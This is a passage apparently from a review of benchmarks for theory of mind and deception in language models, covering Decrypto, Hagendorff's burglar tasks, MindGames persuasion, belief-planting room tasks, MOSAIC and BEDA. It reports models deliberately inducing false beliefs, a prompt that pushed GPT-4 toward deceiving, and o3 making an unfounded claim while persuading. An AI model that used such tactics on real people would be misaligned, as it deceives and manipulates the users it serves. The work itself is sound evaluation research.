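| 80% likely to think of a band | 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4 | 4-1-3, with 80% confidence |
| 80% likely to think of electric current | 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 | 4-1-2, with 80% confidence |

The keywords, hints and history are the same in both rows. Only Alice's belief about Eve differs, and Bob's best guess changes with it, so the task is belief-critical and requires second-order reasoning. If Bob ignored Eve, he would have to guess at random. He would also have to do so on the eighth turn if Eve had no interceptions yet, because one interception could no longer make his team lose and $\varepsilon$ would be 0.

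The two rows are rarely this distinct in ordinary play. If Alice judges Eve correctly, Bob can ignore Alice's beliefs and consider only what Eve would guess. He can even ignore Eve and follow a rule such as "when a hint fits two keywords, choose the one whose earlier hints it resembles less". In the model, the best play depends on nested beliefs, but a player could make most of the same choices by comparing words.

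Lupu and colleagues also work out how much Alice loses by misjudging Eve when Bob is sure to understand her hints. For a given $\lambda$, part of the loss grows with the distance between the hints Alice tends to choose and those she would choose if she understood Eve. She doesn't need an accurate estimate of Eve's chances for every hint, though. If she always picks the hint she thinks is safest, she can greatly overestimate Eve as long as she is right about which hint is safest.

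### Programs that match words

Lupu and colleagues compared language models with two much simpler programs, built on the word embeddings GloVe and Word2Vec. An embedding gives each word a list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. As Alice, each program picks at random from the 16 nouns most similar to the keyword, leaving out any noun that is closer to another keyword or that it has already used. As Bob, it matches each hint to the most similar keyword. As Eve, it averages the past hints for each digit and finds the best overall match.

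The table shows some of the results with Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. Each pair played 32 games, three times over.

| Alice | Bob | Games ending in miscommunication | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | Word2Vec | 0% | 5.56 |
| Word2Vec | GloVe | 1% | 5.36 |
| Word2Vec | GPT-4o | 34% | 4.79 |
| Word2Vec | Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 3.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | the same model | 3% | 4.35 |
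| Llama 3.1 70B | the same model | 1% | 4.16 |
| GPT-4o | the same model | 0% | 4.00 |

Pairs of word-matching programs outlasted every pair of language models. The programs have an advantage, because both follow a method agreed beforehand, and when they also share an embedding, Bob cannot misread Alice's hints. Lupu and colleagues describe the shared-embedding case as perfect theory of mind and treat it as an upper bound. It might be more accurate to say that sharing an embedding removes the need for theory of mind, since Alice and Bob then have the same word associations.

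Even so, the agreement cannot explain the third row. GPT-4o lasted longer with Word2Vec as Alice than with a copy of itself, although it and Word2Vec had agreed on nothing and misunderstood each other in a third of their games. The language models' weakness was giving hints. GPT-4o almost never misread a hint from another language model, but Eve could read those hints too, and nearly all of those games ended in interception.

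In one game with GPT-4o as Eve, Llama 3.1 8B had already hinted at *horse* with *steed*, *charger* and *mount*, and at *house* with *dwelling*, *abode*, *mansion* and *residence*. When Eve needed one more interception to win, Llama chose *beast* for *horse* and *shelter* for *house*. An opponent who has seen the earlier hints hardly needs the keywords to decode these, so Llama was playing as if $\varepsilon$ were 0 in the formula.

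The instructions may have encouraged this. Their worked example for Alice gives *heat* and then *flame* as hints for *fire*, and explains that the new hint should be related to the keyword but different from the last one. Llama repeated that explanation almost word for word. Lupu and colleagues tried 625 combinations of prompts with the two Llama models and found that game length barely changed, which is evidence against a simple prompting problem. The people in their study saw the same example and did better.

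The word-matching Alice does not model Eve either. Her hints are harder to intercept because she draws them at random from 16 words and never repeats one. Llama 3.1 8B, in another game, used *spook* twice for the same keyword. Lasting longer in Decrypto is therefore weak evidence that a player is modelling anyone, as is counting moves in rock-paper-scissors.

The programs do badly when their partner's associations differ from theirs. Lupu and colleagues varied how many candidate words Alice could draw on. With 50, GloVe might hint at *fire* with *oil*, which is not among the thousand words that Word2Vec places closest to *fire*. With more than 128, most games between the two embeddings ended in miscommunication, although each still played very well with itself. The same gap between self-play and cross-play thus appears without any training on the game. Language models showed no such gap among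 themselves, perhaps because they all gave hints that anybody could understand. Copies of one model could still misunderstand each other. Playing as Alice, Llama 3.1 8B gave *biology* as a hint for *cell*, and playing as Bob, it took the hint to mean *mother*.

### Ten human games, replayed

Human partners are a harder test of whether a player can work out what someone else means. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played as Alice and Bob against Llama 3.1 70B. The players were not experts, and the researchers do not claim they were representative. The human players won four games, with 11 miscommunications and 12 interceptions in all. The similar counts suggest they risked confusing Bob to keep Eve from understanding the messages.

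The researchers then replayed the human hints with other players as Bob or Eve. The figures for the replays are averages of three runs.

| Player | As Eve: interceptions | As Eve: games the people won | As Bob: miscommunications | As Bob: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 8.0 | 40% | 20.0 | 0% |
| GloVe | 9.0 | 20% | 20.0 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.3 | 47% | 18.7 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 37% | 17.3 | 3% |
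| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.0 | 20% | 18.7 | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 14.0 | 20% | 12.7 | 17% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 11 | 40% |

With people, the word-matching programs always had twenty miscommunications in ten games, the worst possible result, even though their method had beaten the language models in self-play. Claude 3.7 came closest to the human Bobs. DeepSeek-R1 was the best Eve but misread people about as often as Llama did, which shows that the two roles need different skills. Eve looks for patterns in a list of past hints, while Bob has to understand why a particular person thought a word would work as a hint.

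Bob also has to know a lot about the world. In a sample game that illustrates the interface, Alice hints at *issue* with *github* and at *condition* with *shampoo*. A player who doesn't associate shampoo with conditioner will miss the second hint, however well they understand Alice's situation. So a miscommunication can come from a gap in shared knowledge as easily as from a failure to consider the other player.

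The replays have two limitations. Alice could not react to the new Bob, whereas a real partner would probably have given easier hints after a first misunderstanding. There were also only ten games. Llama 3.1 70B, which was Eve in the original games, intercepted 12 codes then but averaged only 8.3 when it saw the same hints again. Differences of two or three codes between models therefore mean little, including the difference between the original Llama 3.1 8B, which intercepted 6.3 codes, and a version trained on theory-of-mind stories, which intercepted 4.0.

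### What did Eve believe a moment ago?

Game scores reflect many abilities at once, so Lupu and colleagues put separate tests inside the game. Two of these tests adapt an experiment by the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington, in which children see a Smarties box that turns out to contain pencils. Researchers then ask each child what they thought was in the box before it was opened, and what another child would think. Young children often answer "pencils" to both questions.

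In Decrypto, the past hints play the part of the closed box and the keywords play the part of the pencils. The researchers gave the model playing Eve three prompts, each separate from the others:

- Prompt A asked what the four keywords were.
- Prompt B revealed the keywords and asked what Eve had thought they were.
- Prompt C revealed the keywords and asked what a second interceptor would have thought.

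They kept only the turns where the answer to A was wrong. A model passed the weak test if its answer to B or C differed from the real keywords. To pass the strong test, it had to repeat its answer to A exactly.

Most models did well on the weak tests, with Llama 3.1 70B slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. No model passed the strong tests more than 10% of the time.

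The weak test is too easy to establish much. Since the researchers removed every turn on which Eve had guessed correctly, any answer other than the revealed keywords passes, even if the model has no idea what Eve believed. The test needs a matching set of turns on which Eve was right, for the same reason that false-belief stories need true-belief ones.

The strong test is too hard for a reason that has little to do with modeling other minds. A child who said "Smarties" a minute ago can remember saying it, but the model answering prompt B has no record of its answer to prompt A. It has to work out its guess again, and some of that guess may have been arbitrary. In the *star* and *jazz* game, the first code was 1-4-2, so on the second turn Eve had no hint for the third keyword. She could have guessed almost any noun, yet the strong test requires her to guess the same one twice. Lupu and colleagues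 ran these tests with the models' randomness set to zero, but the prompts were still worded differently, so the guesses could differ too.

Another problem with the strong version of prompt C is that two sensible interceptors can disagree. If Eve guessed *storm* for the third keyword, she might reasonably expect someone else to guess *electricity*. The researchers would mark her wrong for attributing to another person a false belief that differs from her own.

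Lupu and colleagues recognise that success probably requires a self-consistent representation of the keywords, or at least strong counterfactual reasoning. The low scores are therefore better evidence about consistency than about theory of mind. To separate the two, researchers could ask for Eve's guess a second time in new words, without revealing the keywords, and measure how often the model repeats it. If the model repeated its guess 60% of the time before the reveal and 10% after it, knowing the answer would be distorting its account of what it had believed. If the rate were 10% both times, the strong test would have measured only instability.

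### Predicting Eve's guess

The third test produced the most revealing errors. After Alice gives her hints, the researchers ask her to predict Eve's guess. This is a version of Jean Piaget's three-mountains problem, in which a child has to say what a model landscape looks like from somebody else's seat.

Eve intercepted on about 52% of turns. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would do so on nearly all of them.

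That figure should be interpreted cautiously because Alice has to name a single code. By the later turns, the true code may well be Eve's most likely guess, even if she has only a 40% chance of getting it. A model that always named the true code would predict Eve's guess correctly 52% of the time. This probably explains why Llama was less accurate at predicting Eve's guesses, even though it looked more sensible on this measure. Asking Alice for the probability of an interception would have avoided the problem.

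That excuse does not apply on the first turn. With no past hints, Eve may guess that *slope* refers to a hill, but she cannot know whether *hill* is keyword 1, 2, 3 or 4. All 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible codes are equally likely to her, so on average she will fail 23 times out of 24.

Lupu and colleagues reproduce what several models wrote on one such turn, with the keywords *hill*, *library*, *material* and *marriage* and the code 1-4-3. Llama 3.1 70B said that Eve's guess was likely to be random, and predicted 2-3-4. That prediction is no better than 1-4-3, but the reasoning behind it differs from that of the other models. Claude 3.7 listed the four keywords as things Eve knew, which contradicts the rules, and concluded that "a logical interceptor" would guess 1-4-3. o1 made the same mistake.

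The researchers then added a reminder that Eve did not know the keywords. o1 acknowledged this, supposed that Eve would think of a hill, a marriage and a material, and turned these into 1-4-3 using "some consistent numbering system", which Eve does not have. o1 could state what Eve didn't know but still used its own knowledge to predict her reasoning. This is a clear failure of perspective-taking that neither inconsistency nor a strict marking scheme can explain.

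Lupu and colleagues call this a double failure, because an Alice who expects an interception should have chosen different hints. The second failure may follow from the first. An Alice who mistakenly believes Eve has the keywords would have no reason to be subtle, because she would expect Eve to understand any hint that Bob could. Nobody knows whether the models held this belief while they were choosing their hints, since the question came afterwards.

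### Do reasoning models do worse?

Lupu and colleagues conclude that newer reasoning models are significantly worse than older models at some of these tasks. They suggest that training on problems with checkable answers may reward a model for always giving a definite answer, even though the right answer here is that Eve can only guess.

The evidence that reasoning models do worse in general than earlier models is thin. Llama's lead on the weak tests was slight, and every model failed the strong tests. On predicting Eve, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, made the same error as Claude 3.7 and o1. The contrast is between Llama 3.1 70B and the other models, and results from one model cannot show what reasoning training does. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* goes further and reports that reasoning models do worse in Decrypto than their predecessors, but it does not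 separate the embedded tests from the game. But in the replayed human games, the best Bob and the two best Eves were all reasoning models.

Newer models may not share the problem. In their January 2026 study, de Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes worked through a character's perspective unprompted. But those models were reading about other people, whereas Alice holds the secret herself and has to set it aside. People also still did better than the newer models in *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a 2026 rerun of an older test that asks questions about beliefs. One of its scores requires a model to answer every belief question about a scenario correctly. Decrypto's strong tests also require consistency, but during play rather than on written scenarios.

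The version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* accepted at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 keeps the claim about reasoning models. It narrows the claim that language models lag behind people and word-matching programs, applying it only to "key game metrics", and compares the models' gaps to those of children under five. The comparison suits the models that answered as if Eve could see the keywords, but it fits the 2025 Smarties results less well. Young children typically fail that test by saying they knew about the pencils all along, and most of the models did not make that mistake.

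## How do games test whether an agent can plant a false belief?

Alice can beat Eve in Decrypto by leaving her unsure, but to deceive Eve, she would have to make her believe something false. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) uses a standard definition from the study of animals and people, in which one agent deceives another if it intentionally induces a false belief in the other and benefits as a result. We can't directly observe a language model's intentions, so Hagendorff judges deception by behaviour alone. The model must induce false beliefs systematically and to its own advantage, so accidental factual errors don't count. This section uses the same behavioural definition.

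### Lying and deceiving

A speaker who knows the truth can say something false without thinking about the listener, but getting the listener to believe it is harder. Suppose a guard wants to keep a thief away from a jewel in the red box. Saying "it's in the blue box" works if the thief trusts the guard, fails if the thief has already looked in the blue box, and backfires if the thief expects a lie, in which case the guard does better by telling the truth. The guard could also say nothing and leave an empty jewel case beside the blue box. A false statement is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception, and the best action depends on what the thief knows and expects.

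Hagendorff tested ten models on short written scenarios of this kind in July 2023. In one, a burglar asks which of two rooms holds an expensive item, and the model says which room it would point to. In another, the model chooses which of two boxes to label as containing the item. Each scenario also has a harder version, in which a friend tells the model that the burglar expects a trick. To deceive the burglar, the model must then indicate the real location, so that the burglar looks in the other one. The table gives the percentage of answers that would have deceived the burglar.

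| Player | Rooms, trusting burglar | Rooms, forewarned burglar | Labels, trusting burglar | Labels, forewarned burglar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: always indicate the wrong place | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 89.6 | 5.8 | 97.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 98.3 | 11.7 | 100 | 62.1 |

ChatGPT behaved much like the rule, and so did GPT-4 with the rooms. Honesty cannot explain the low scores, because telling the truth was the winning move against a forewarned burglar. GPT-4 could also predict where a forewarned person would look, answering correctly 95.4% of the time for rooms and 98.8% for labels when Hagendorff asked it directly. He noticed that the models often lost track of which item was where. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge raised its scores against forewarned burglars to 70.0% and 72.9%, but ChatGPT did not improve.

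### A persuader that may not lie

The burglar tasks give the model everything it needs to know about the burglar. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames, in which the player must first find out what the other party knows and wants. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, for example three AI policies. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust, which makes nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only five, and it likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things.

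The rules bar false statements, so the persuader can only choose which facts to reveal. Moore and colleagues used a program to find combinations of facts and preferences with these properties:

- With the five facts it starts with, the target prefers proposal C.
- With all nine facts, it prefers proposal B.
- With the right two extra facts, it prefers proposal A.

In one game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose option A over B and C. The target dislikes fast development and likes public trust. It switches to A if it learns that A slows development and C speeds it up. If it also learns that B slows development and increases trust, it chooses B, and the persuader cannot take the information back. A persuader who wins has left the target wrongly thinking that A suits it best, without saying anything untrue.

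The target is a simple program that accepts each fact as true and chooses the proposal that best fits its preferences. It truthfully answers questions about its knowledge and preferences but never volunteers information. The persuader has to ask for this information in the main condition but can see it from the start in the baseline condition.

Revealing facts at random rarely works, because the persuader must reveal two particular facts and avoid two others. If it makes $n$ random disclosures, possibly repeating itself, its chance of winning is

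$$\frac{7^n-2\cdot 6^n+5^n}{9^n}.$$

Of the $9^n$ equally likely sequences of $n$ disclosures, $7^n$ avoid both harmful facts. For each of the two necessary facts, the formula subtracts the $6^n$ of those sequences that miss it. It then adds back the $5^n$ that miss both, because it has subtracted them twice. A random sequence's chance of success peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures. Moore and colleagues rounded this up to 10% and tested whether players could beat it.

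A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), ran the test on o3, a newer OpenAI reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Persuader | Main condition | Baseline condition |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29 | 22 |
| o1-preview (2024) | 10–18 | 78 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Similar to o1-preview | About 70 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 6 | 65 |

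The range for o1-preview comes from an inconsistency in the 2025 paper. The paper reports that the model scored 11 points below people, which implies a score of 18%, but also that it scored 68 points higher in the baseline condition, which implies 10%. Either way, its score was not significantly above the 10% benchmark, and neither was o3's. GPT-4o and two Llama models scored 20% or less even in the baseline condition.

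People did no better when they could see what the target knew and wanted, even though people understand that others have beliefs and preferences. Some won every game and others won none. Moore and colleagues suspect that many struggled with the instructions. The 29% is therefore a poor estimate of how well people can model someone else, and a low score in this game can have causes other than an inability to model other minds.

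### Failing to ask

Moore and colleagues attribute o1-preview's failure to its opening moves. It revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, and asked fewer questions. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while the models did so in at most 23%.

Changes to the instructions showed that success depended heavily on asking about the target's preferences. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about them did not help. An example of a perfectly played game raised o1-preview's success in the main condition to 60%. When the researchers replaced free conversation with a menu that made the model choose explicitly between revealing a fact and asking a question, it won 80% of games, about as many as when it could see the answers from the start.

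The researchers ran each variant only 20 times, but an effect this large suggests that o1-preview could represent the target's beliefs and preferences. It could evidently collect and use them once the menu made asking an obvious option. Moore and colleagues reply that knowing which questions to ask is itself essential to theory of mind. That is a fair point about human ability, but a model that needs a prompt to ask has a narrower problem than one that cannot use the answers. The non-reasoning models seem to have been unable to use the answers. The variants made them ask more questions, even to the point of asking about everything in every game, but they still did not win more often.

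o3 fits the first explanation less neatly. In the main condition it asked an average of 4.7 questions per game, not far below the 6.1 that people asked, but it revealed 5.3 facts to their 2.5. In one transcript, it spent its first three messages praising proposal A for speeding up development and increasing trust. Only in the fourth did it check whether the target liked these things, and the target disliked both. o3 then claimed that another effect of A was a "10-point swing" and the rest were minor, although the game describes effects only as increases, decreases or no change. The claim had no effect, because the target responds only to the facts of the game. o3 had said something unfounded without planting any belief.

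Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive strategies, whereas people have a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce choices. They acknowledge that weak multi-step planning, limited working memory or an unusually unhelpful conversation partner could produce the same scores.

### People are easier to persuade

The 2026 study also used people as targets. In the first experiment these people were assigned preferences, and in the second they used their own. In the main condition, o3 won 51% of games in the first experiment and 43% in the second, while human persuaders won 34% and 37%. These differences could be due to chance. In the baseline condition o3 was clearly ahead, winning 66% of games to 35% in the first experiment and 94% to 54% in the second, although the 94% comes from only 18 games.

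In the first of these experiments, o3 averaged only 0.4 questions per game in the main condition. Moore and colleagues calculated that only 2% of the same conversations would have persuaded the original program. People often volunteered what they knew or wanted. They could also break ties in the persuader's favour, whereas the program keeps its first choice when two proposals look equally good.

Much of this success also involved no deception. In 19% of games, the people made choices that were better for them, judged by the full facts, than the program's would have been, and their choices were never worse. Persuading someone is therefore weak evidence that an agent has planted a false belief, or even considered the other person's beliefs. The results also exclude many games. In the first experiment, the researchers dropped 182 of 413 because the target had misjudged which proposal suited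 them before the conversation began.

### Steering what characters see

An agent can also change beliefs without talking. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne test. The agent receives a list of beliefs and has to arrange events so that the characters come to hold them, instead of reading a story and saying what Sally believes.

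In one task, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. Characters go where the agent sends them and notice everything that happens in the room they are in. The agent can therefore bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. The agent can also put objects in containers, take them out, or change their state, for example by setting a laptop's charge to 50%.

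The 24 basic goals combine four subjects (a person's location, an object's location, an object's container and an object's state) with six kinds of belief. Two kinds are first-order (true or false), and the other four are second-order, such as a false belief about someone's true belief. The researchers used each basic goal alone and combined goals into 64 sets of two and 32 sets of three. They placed each of these 120 options in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks. Of these, 440 include at least one false belief.

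Slater and colleagues tested six models and 40 people, who each did 15 tasks. They also turned each task into a set of questions about a story in which the required beliefs come about. The table gives the percentage of the 440 false-belief tasks that each player passed.

| Player | Acting to produce the beliefs | Answering every question about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| People | 54.8 | Not tested |
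| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 0 | 7.3 |

GPT-5 was the only model that beat the human participants. Its lead partly depends on the interface, because the models worked with text while people dragged characters around a picture. Slater and colleagues introduced the picture after people did worse than expected with text in a pilot. They also screened out anyone who failed two simple practice tasks, so the human score of 54.8% comes from people who understood the game.

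Second-order goals were harder than first-order ones for the older models, but the two were about equally hard for the newer models and the people. Adding more goals made the tasks harder. GPT-5 passed only 60–70% of tasks with three, four or five goals (the four- and five-goal tasks came from an additional experiment). It had to keep several beliefs in place at once, and an action that produces one belief can undo another.

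Every model, like the people, did better when all the required beliefs were true. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of those on a true-belief one. Slater and colleagues find this modestly reassuring, since planting false beliefs is the more worrying skill, but the false-belief tasks may simply be harder. An agent can give Olivia a true belief just by letting her see the laptop, but to give her a false one it must also get her out of the way and then move the laptop. The false-belief tasks also include more second-order goals, and the statistical analysis does not adjust for this. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, which suggests it will be less reassuring as models improve.

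Slater and colleagues also report that the models were more sensitive to the setting than people were. For GPT-5, the evidence for this on false-belief tasks is weak, because its success rate varied by about four percentage points between settings, and chance alone could produce roughly that much variation with 88 tasks in each.

The design separates planting a belief from talking persuasively, but it leaves out part of deception because the agent neither benefits from the false beliefs nor has to work out which ones would be useful, since the task lists them. The agent can also achieve many first-order goals with a simple recipe, by showing the character the object, sending the character away, and then moving the object.

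### Guiding or misleading with movement and gaze

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) describes a game called MOSAIC, in which the agent does have something to gain. Two characters stand in a virtual room with two similar boxes, one of which contains a reward. The informed character knows which box it is, but the searcher does not. Over ten rounds, they take turns moving, turning and making facial expressions. In rounds 3, 6 and 9, the searcher also asks a question and the informed character answers. At the end, the box nearest the searcher opens, but if both are equally close, neither opens.

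The informed character wants the searcher to find the reward in the cooperative games and to fail in the competitive ones. Yan and colleagues also vary the instructions, telling the informed character either to act on its own preferences or to consider what the searcher believes. Each model plays 50 games in each of the four resulting conditions. The searcher should find the reward in three of them, including the competitive condition without belief modelling, because there the informed character should head for the reward and give its location away. The searcher should end up at the empty box only in the competitive condition with belief modelling.

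The score for a condition is the proportion of games with the expected result:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[p_i=y].$$

Here $p_i$ is 1 if the searcher finds the reward in game $i$, −1 if it chooses the empty box, and 0 if neither box opens. The expected result $y$ is −1 in the deception condition and 1 in the others. A searcher that always chose a box at random would average 0.5.

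A searcher that always walked to the same box could also score well by luck. If it always chose the left box and the reward was there in 30 of 50 cooperative games, it would score 0.6 without paying attention to anyone. Yan and colleagues therefore measure position bias, the share of games in which the searcher picks its more frequent choice. A value near 1 means location decided the outcome. A low value rules out this habit but does not show that the searcher was following signals, because random choices also produce a low value.

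None of the 11 vision-language models, which process images as well as text, did well across the conditions. Three usually left the searcher undecided, and five chose largely by position. The other three (MiniCPM 8B, InternVL 14B and Qwen3-VL 4B) had less position bias but still did not connect one character's signals to the other's choices. In cooperative games, InternVL 14B moved and looked clearly towards the reward, but the searcher's choices were almost unrelated to these signals. Telling the models to consider the searcher's beliefs did not reliably change their behaviour as intended.

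PCM-LLM, a system that combines a language model with a hand-built module for representing beliefs, produced the expected results in all four conditions. Yan and colleagues say it deceived the searcher in the last one, but it is unclear from their measures how it did so. On a scale from −1 (consistently away from the reward) to 1 (consistently towards it), its gaze scored 0.74 when it was supposed to mislead, and its movement was also strongly towards the reward. The searcher tended to go the other way, perhaps because it believed a misleading answer to one of its questions or distrusted a competitor's movements.

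A searcher that misses the reward because it is confused can look the same as one that has been deceived. When the researchers trained InternVL 8B to imitate PCM-LLM's individual actions, its score in the deception condition rose from about 0.4 to 0.7, but its cooperative scores fell. The searcher tended to go against the signals in every condition, which looks like being deceived in a competitive game but like poor play in a cooperative one.

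All the vision-language models had at most about 15 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The findings therefore do not cover frontier models. Yan and colleagues also have not tested people, so nobody knows how well a human pair would do with the same signals.

### Supplying the burglar's beliefs

If models deceive badly because they misjudge what the other player knows, giving them this information should help. *BEDA* (Li, Li et al., 2025) tests this with a longer version of Hagendorff's burglar game. A language model plays a keeper who tries to talk a burglar into opening the wrong one of two containers. The burglar may have looked inside one earlier, heard a noise from one, or heard that the keeper might lie. A small separate network estimates from the conversation which of these facts the burglar knows, with 89% accuracy. The keeper then receives the facts that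 the burglar probably does not know.

Li and colleagues define an "adversarial" statement of a fact $E$ by two conditions:

$$P_A(E)\geq 1-\epsilon,\qquad P_A(\neg K_B E)\geq 1-\epsilon.$$

Speaker $A$ must be nearly certain that $E$ is true and that listener $B$ does not know it, where $\epsilon$ is the amount of doubt allowed. These conditions identify facts that could be useful in a deception, but they do not define deception, because a speaker who tells a teammate where to find the key also meets them.

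The table shows how often the burglar opened the wrong container, as a percentage. The last row averages all seven models in the experiment.

| Keeper | No estimates | Step-by-step reasoning | Random estimates | BEDA's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.7 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.2 | 63.9 | 80.9 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.3 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 46.1 |
| Average of seven models | 56.9 | 52.8 | 58.8 | 68.3 |

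Random estimates raised the average by about 2 points, compared with more than 11 for BEDA's, so the benefit came mostly from the accuracy of the estimates, not from the extra text in the prompt. But a burglar choosing at random would open the wrong container half the time, so Llama 3.1 8B still did worse than a silent keeper would have done against such a burglar.

One successful game shows how an accurate estimate can help. The watch was in a resin container, and the burglar did not know that a noise had come from that container. The keeper mentioned the noise as a reason to be suspicious of it, and the burglar opened the other one. In a failed game, the burglar had already seen a painting inside a pouch, but the estimate was that he hadn't. The keeper also ignored the rest of the information and kept insisting that the painting was elsewhere, and the burglar opened the pouch.

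BEDA also selects what the keeper should talk about, so the improvement doesn't come from belief estimates alone. In a cooperative game from the same study, two players try to identify a mutual friend. GPT-4 succeeded 75.0% of the time without belief estimates, 76.0% when given all of them, and 82.5% with BEDA, which narrowed them down to the relevant ones.

### Missing beliefs, poor planning or reluctance?

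Each of these games defeats some strategies that do not require a model of the other player, but leaves others open.

| Game | What the design or its checks catch | What could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar tasks, both versions together | Always indicating the wrong place | Telling the truth whenever the text mentions a warning |
| Planning test, main condition | Lying, rhetoric and revealing everything | Asking standard questions, then checking every set of facts to reveal |
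| Room-steering tasks | Persuasive talk | Showing an object, removing the witness, then moving it |
| MOSAIC | Always walking to the same box | Facing a searcher that fails without any help |
| BEDA's keeper and burglar | Gains that come merely from a longer prompt | Telling the same lie to every trusting burglar |

The planning test leaves the least room for a shortcut. The target lacks four facts, so a program could check all 2⁴ = 16 subsets of them, but it would first have to find out what the target knows and wants, then use both to predict the target's choice. Such a program would nearly have the ability that Moore and colleagues set out to measure.

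Giving a player the missing information helps locate a failure, as with Ackerman's list of who knew what. In the planning test, o3 rose from 6% to 65% when given this information, so its main difficulty was obtaining it or waiting for it. GPT-4o scored low in the baseline condition even though it already had everything it needed, which points to a problem with planning. The three middle models in the room-steering study also seem to plan poorly, because they answered over 80% of the question sets correctly but produced the required beliefs in fewer than half of the tasks.

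Reluctance to deceive is harder to measure. ChatGPT sometimes declined to answer Hagendorff's questions about rooms until he told it how to begin its reply. Other prompts changed how often models deceived without making them more capable. When the room scenario gave no reason to mislead anyone, GPT-4 indicated the wrong room in 0.4% of cases, but this rose to 59.6% after a prompt had it imagine using unethical strategies against rivals. As in Ackerman's game, a low rate of deception is therefore weak evidence that a model can't deceive. The same applies to rates of bluffing in poker and lying in the party game Among Us.

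Reluctance cannot explain o3's failure in the main condition of the planning test, because it was willing to mislead the same target by the same means in the baseline condition. Reluctance could explain part of the gap between true and false beliefs in the room-steering study, though people showed the gap too. Slater and colleagues gave the agent no reason to want the target to hold any of the beliefs, so their tasks could be adapted to test for reluctance by adding reasons. One version could ask the agent to keep Olivia from finding her birthday present, and another could ask it to keep her from finding her stolen laptop, with identical steps in both. A model that succeeded with the present but failed with the laptop would show that it can plant the belief and that something about the purpose caused the failure.

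## Can an agent play well without modelling its opponent?

The guard and the persuader in the last section did best by working out what a particular opponent believed. In many bluffing games, a player can instead lie at random, at a rate calculated from the rules that no opponent can exploit. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) tested language models on one such game, Strategic Claim, in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*.

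### Bluffing at a calculated rate

Two players each receive a secret number from 1 to 6. Each claims a number at least as high as their own and sets a threshold, committing to challenge any claim that reaches it. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. A challenger who catches a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the claim was honest, the challenger loses 2 and the claimant gains 2.

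Let $q$ be the probability that a claim is a bluff. Challenging it earns nothing on average when

$$4q-2(1-q)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A player should challenge claims that have more than a one-third chance of being bluffs and leave the others alone. At exactly one third, challenging makes no difference.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed an equilibrium in which every claim sits at this point. A player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, equally often. A player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, equally often, and a player with a 3 or more tells the truth. A claim of 6 then comes from an honest 6 with probability 1/6 and from a bluffing 1 with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, which gives

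$$q=\frac{1/12}{1/12+1/6}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

The same calculation works for claims of 3, 4 and 5. The thresholds work similarly against the opponent's bluffs. The player sets a threshold of 4, 5 or 6 with probability 3/16 each, and otherwise never challenges. A higher bluff beats more of the player's claims but also draws more challenges. These effects cancel, so any bluff from 3 to 6 is worth 0.25 points on average.

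A player who follows this strategy averages at least 11/8 points a round against any opponent, and no opponent can average more than 11/8 against it. The two players' points add up to 3 each round, or to 2 when their claims tie. The player claims 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally often, so ties happen at most a quarter of the time. The player therefore averages at least 3 − 1/4 − 11/8 = 11/8.

A short program with a random number generator could do this without remembering any of its opponent's moves. Like random play in rock-paper-scissors, it would miss points against a predictable opponent. If the opponent never bluffs, the program's challenges always fail and lose it 0.375 points a round. If the opponent always claims 6, challenging every time would earn 3 points a round from challenges, but the program earns only about 1.7. A good score is therefore evidence that an agent adapts to its opponent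 only if it is higher than the random strategy would have earned against the same opponent.

### What the models did

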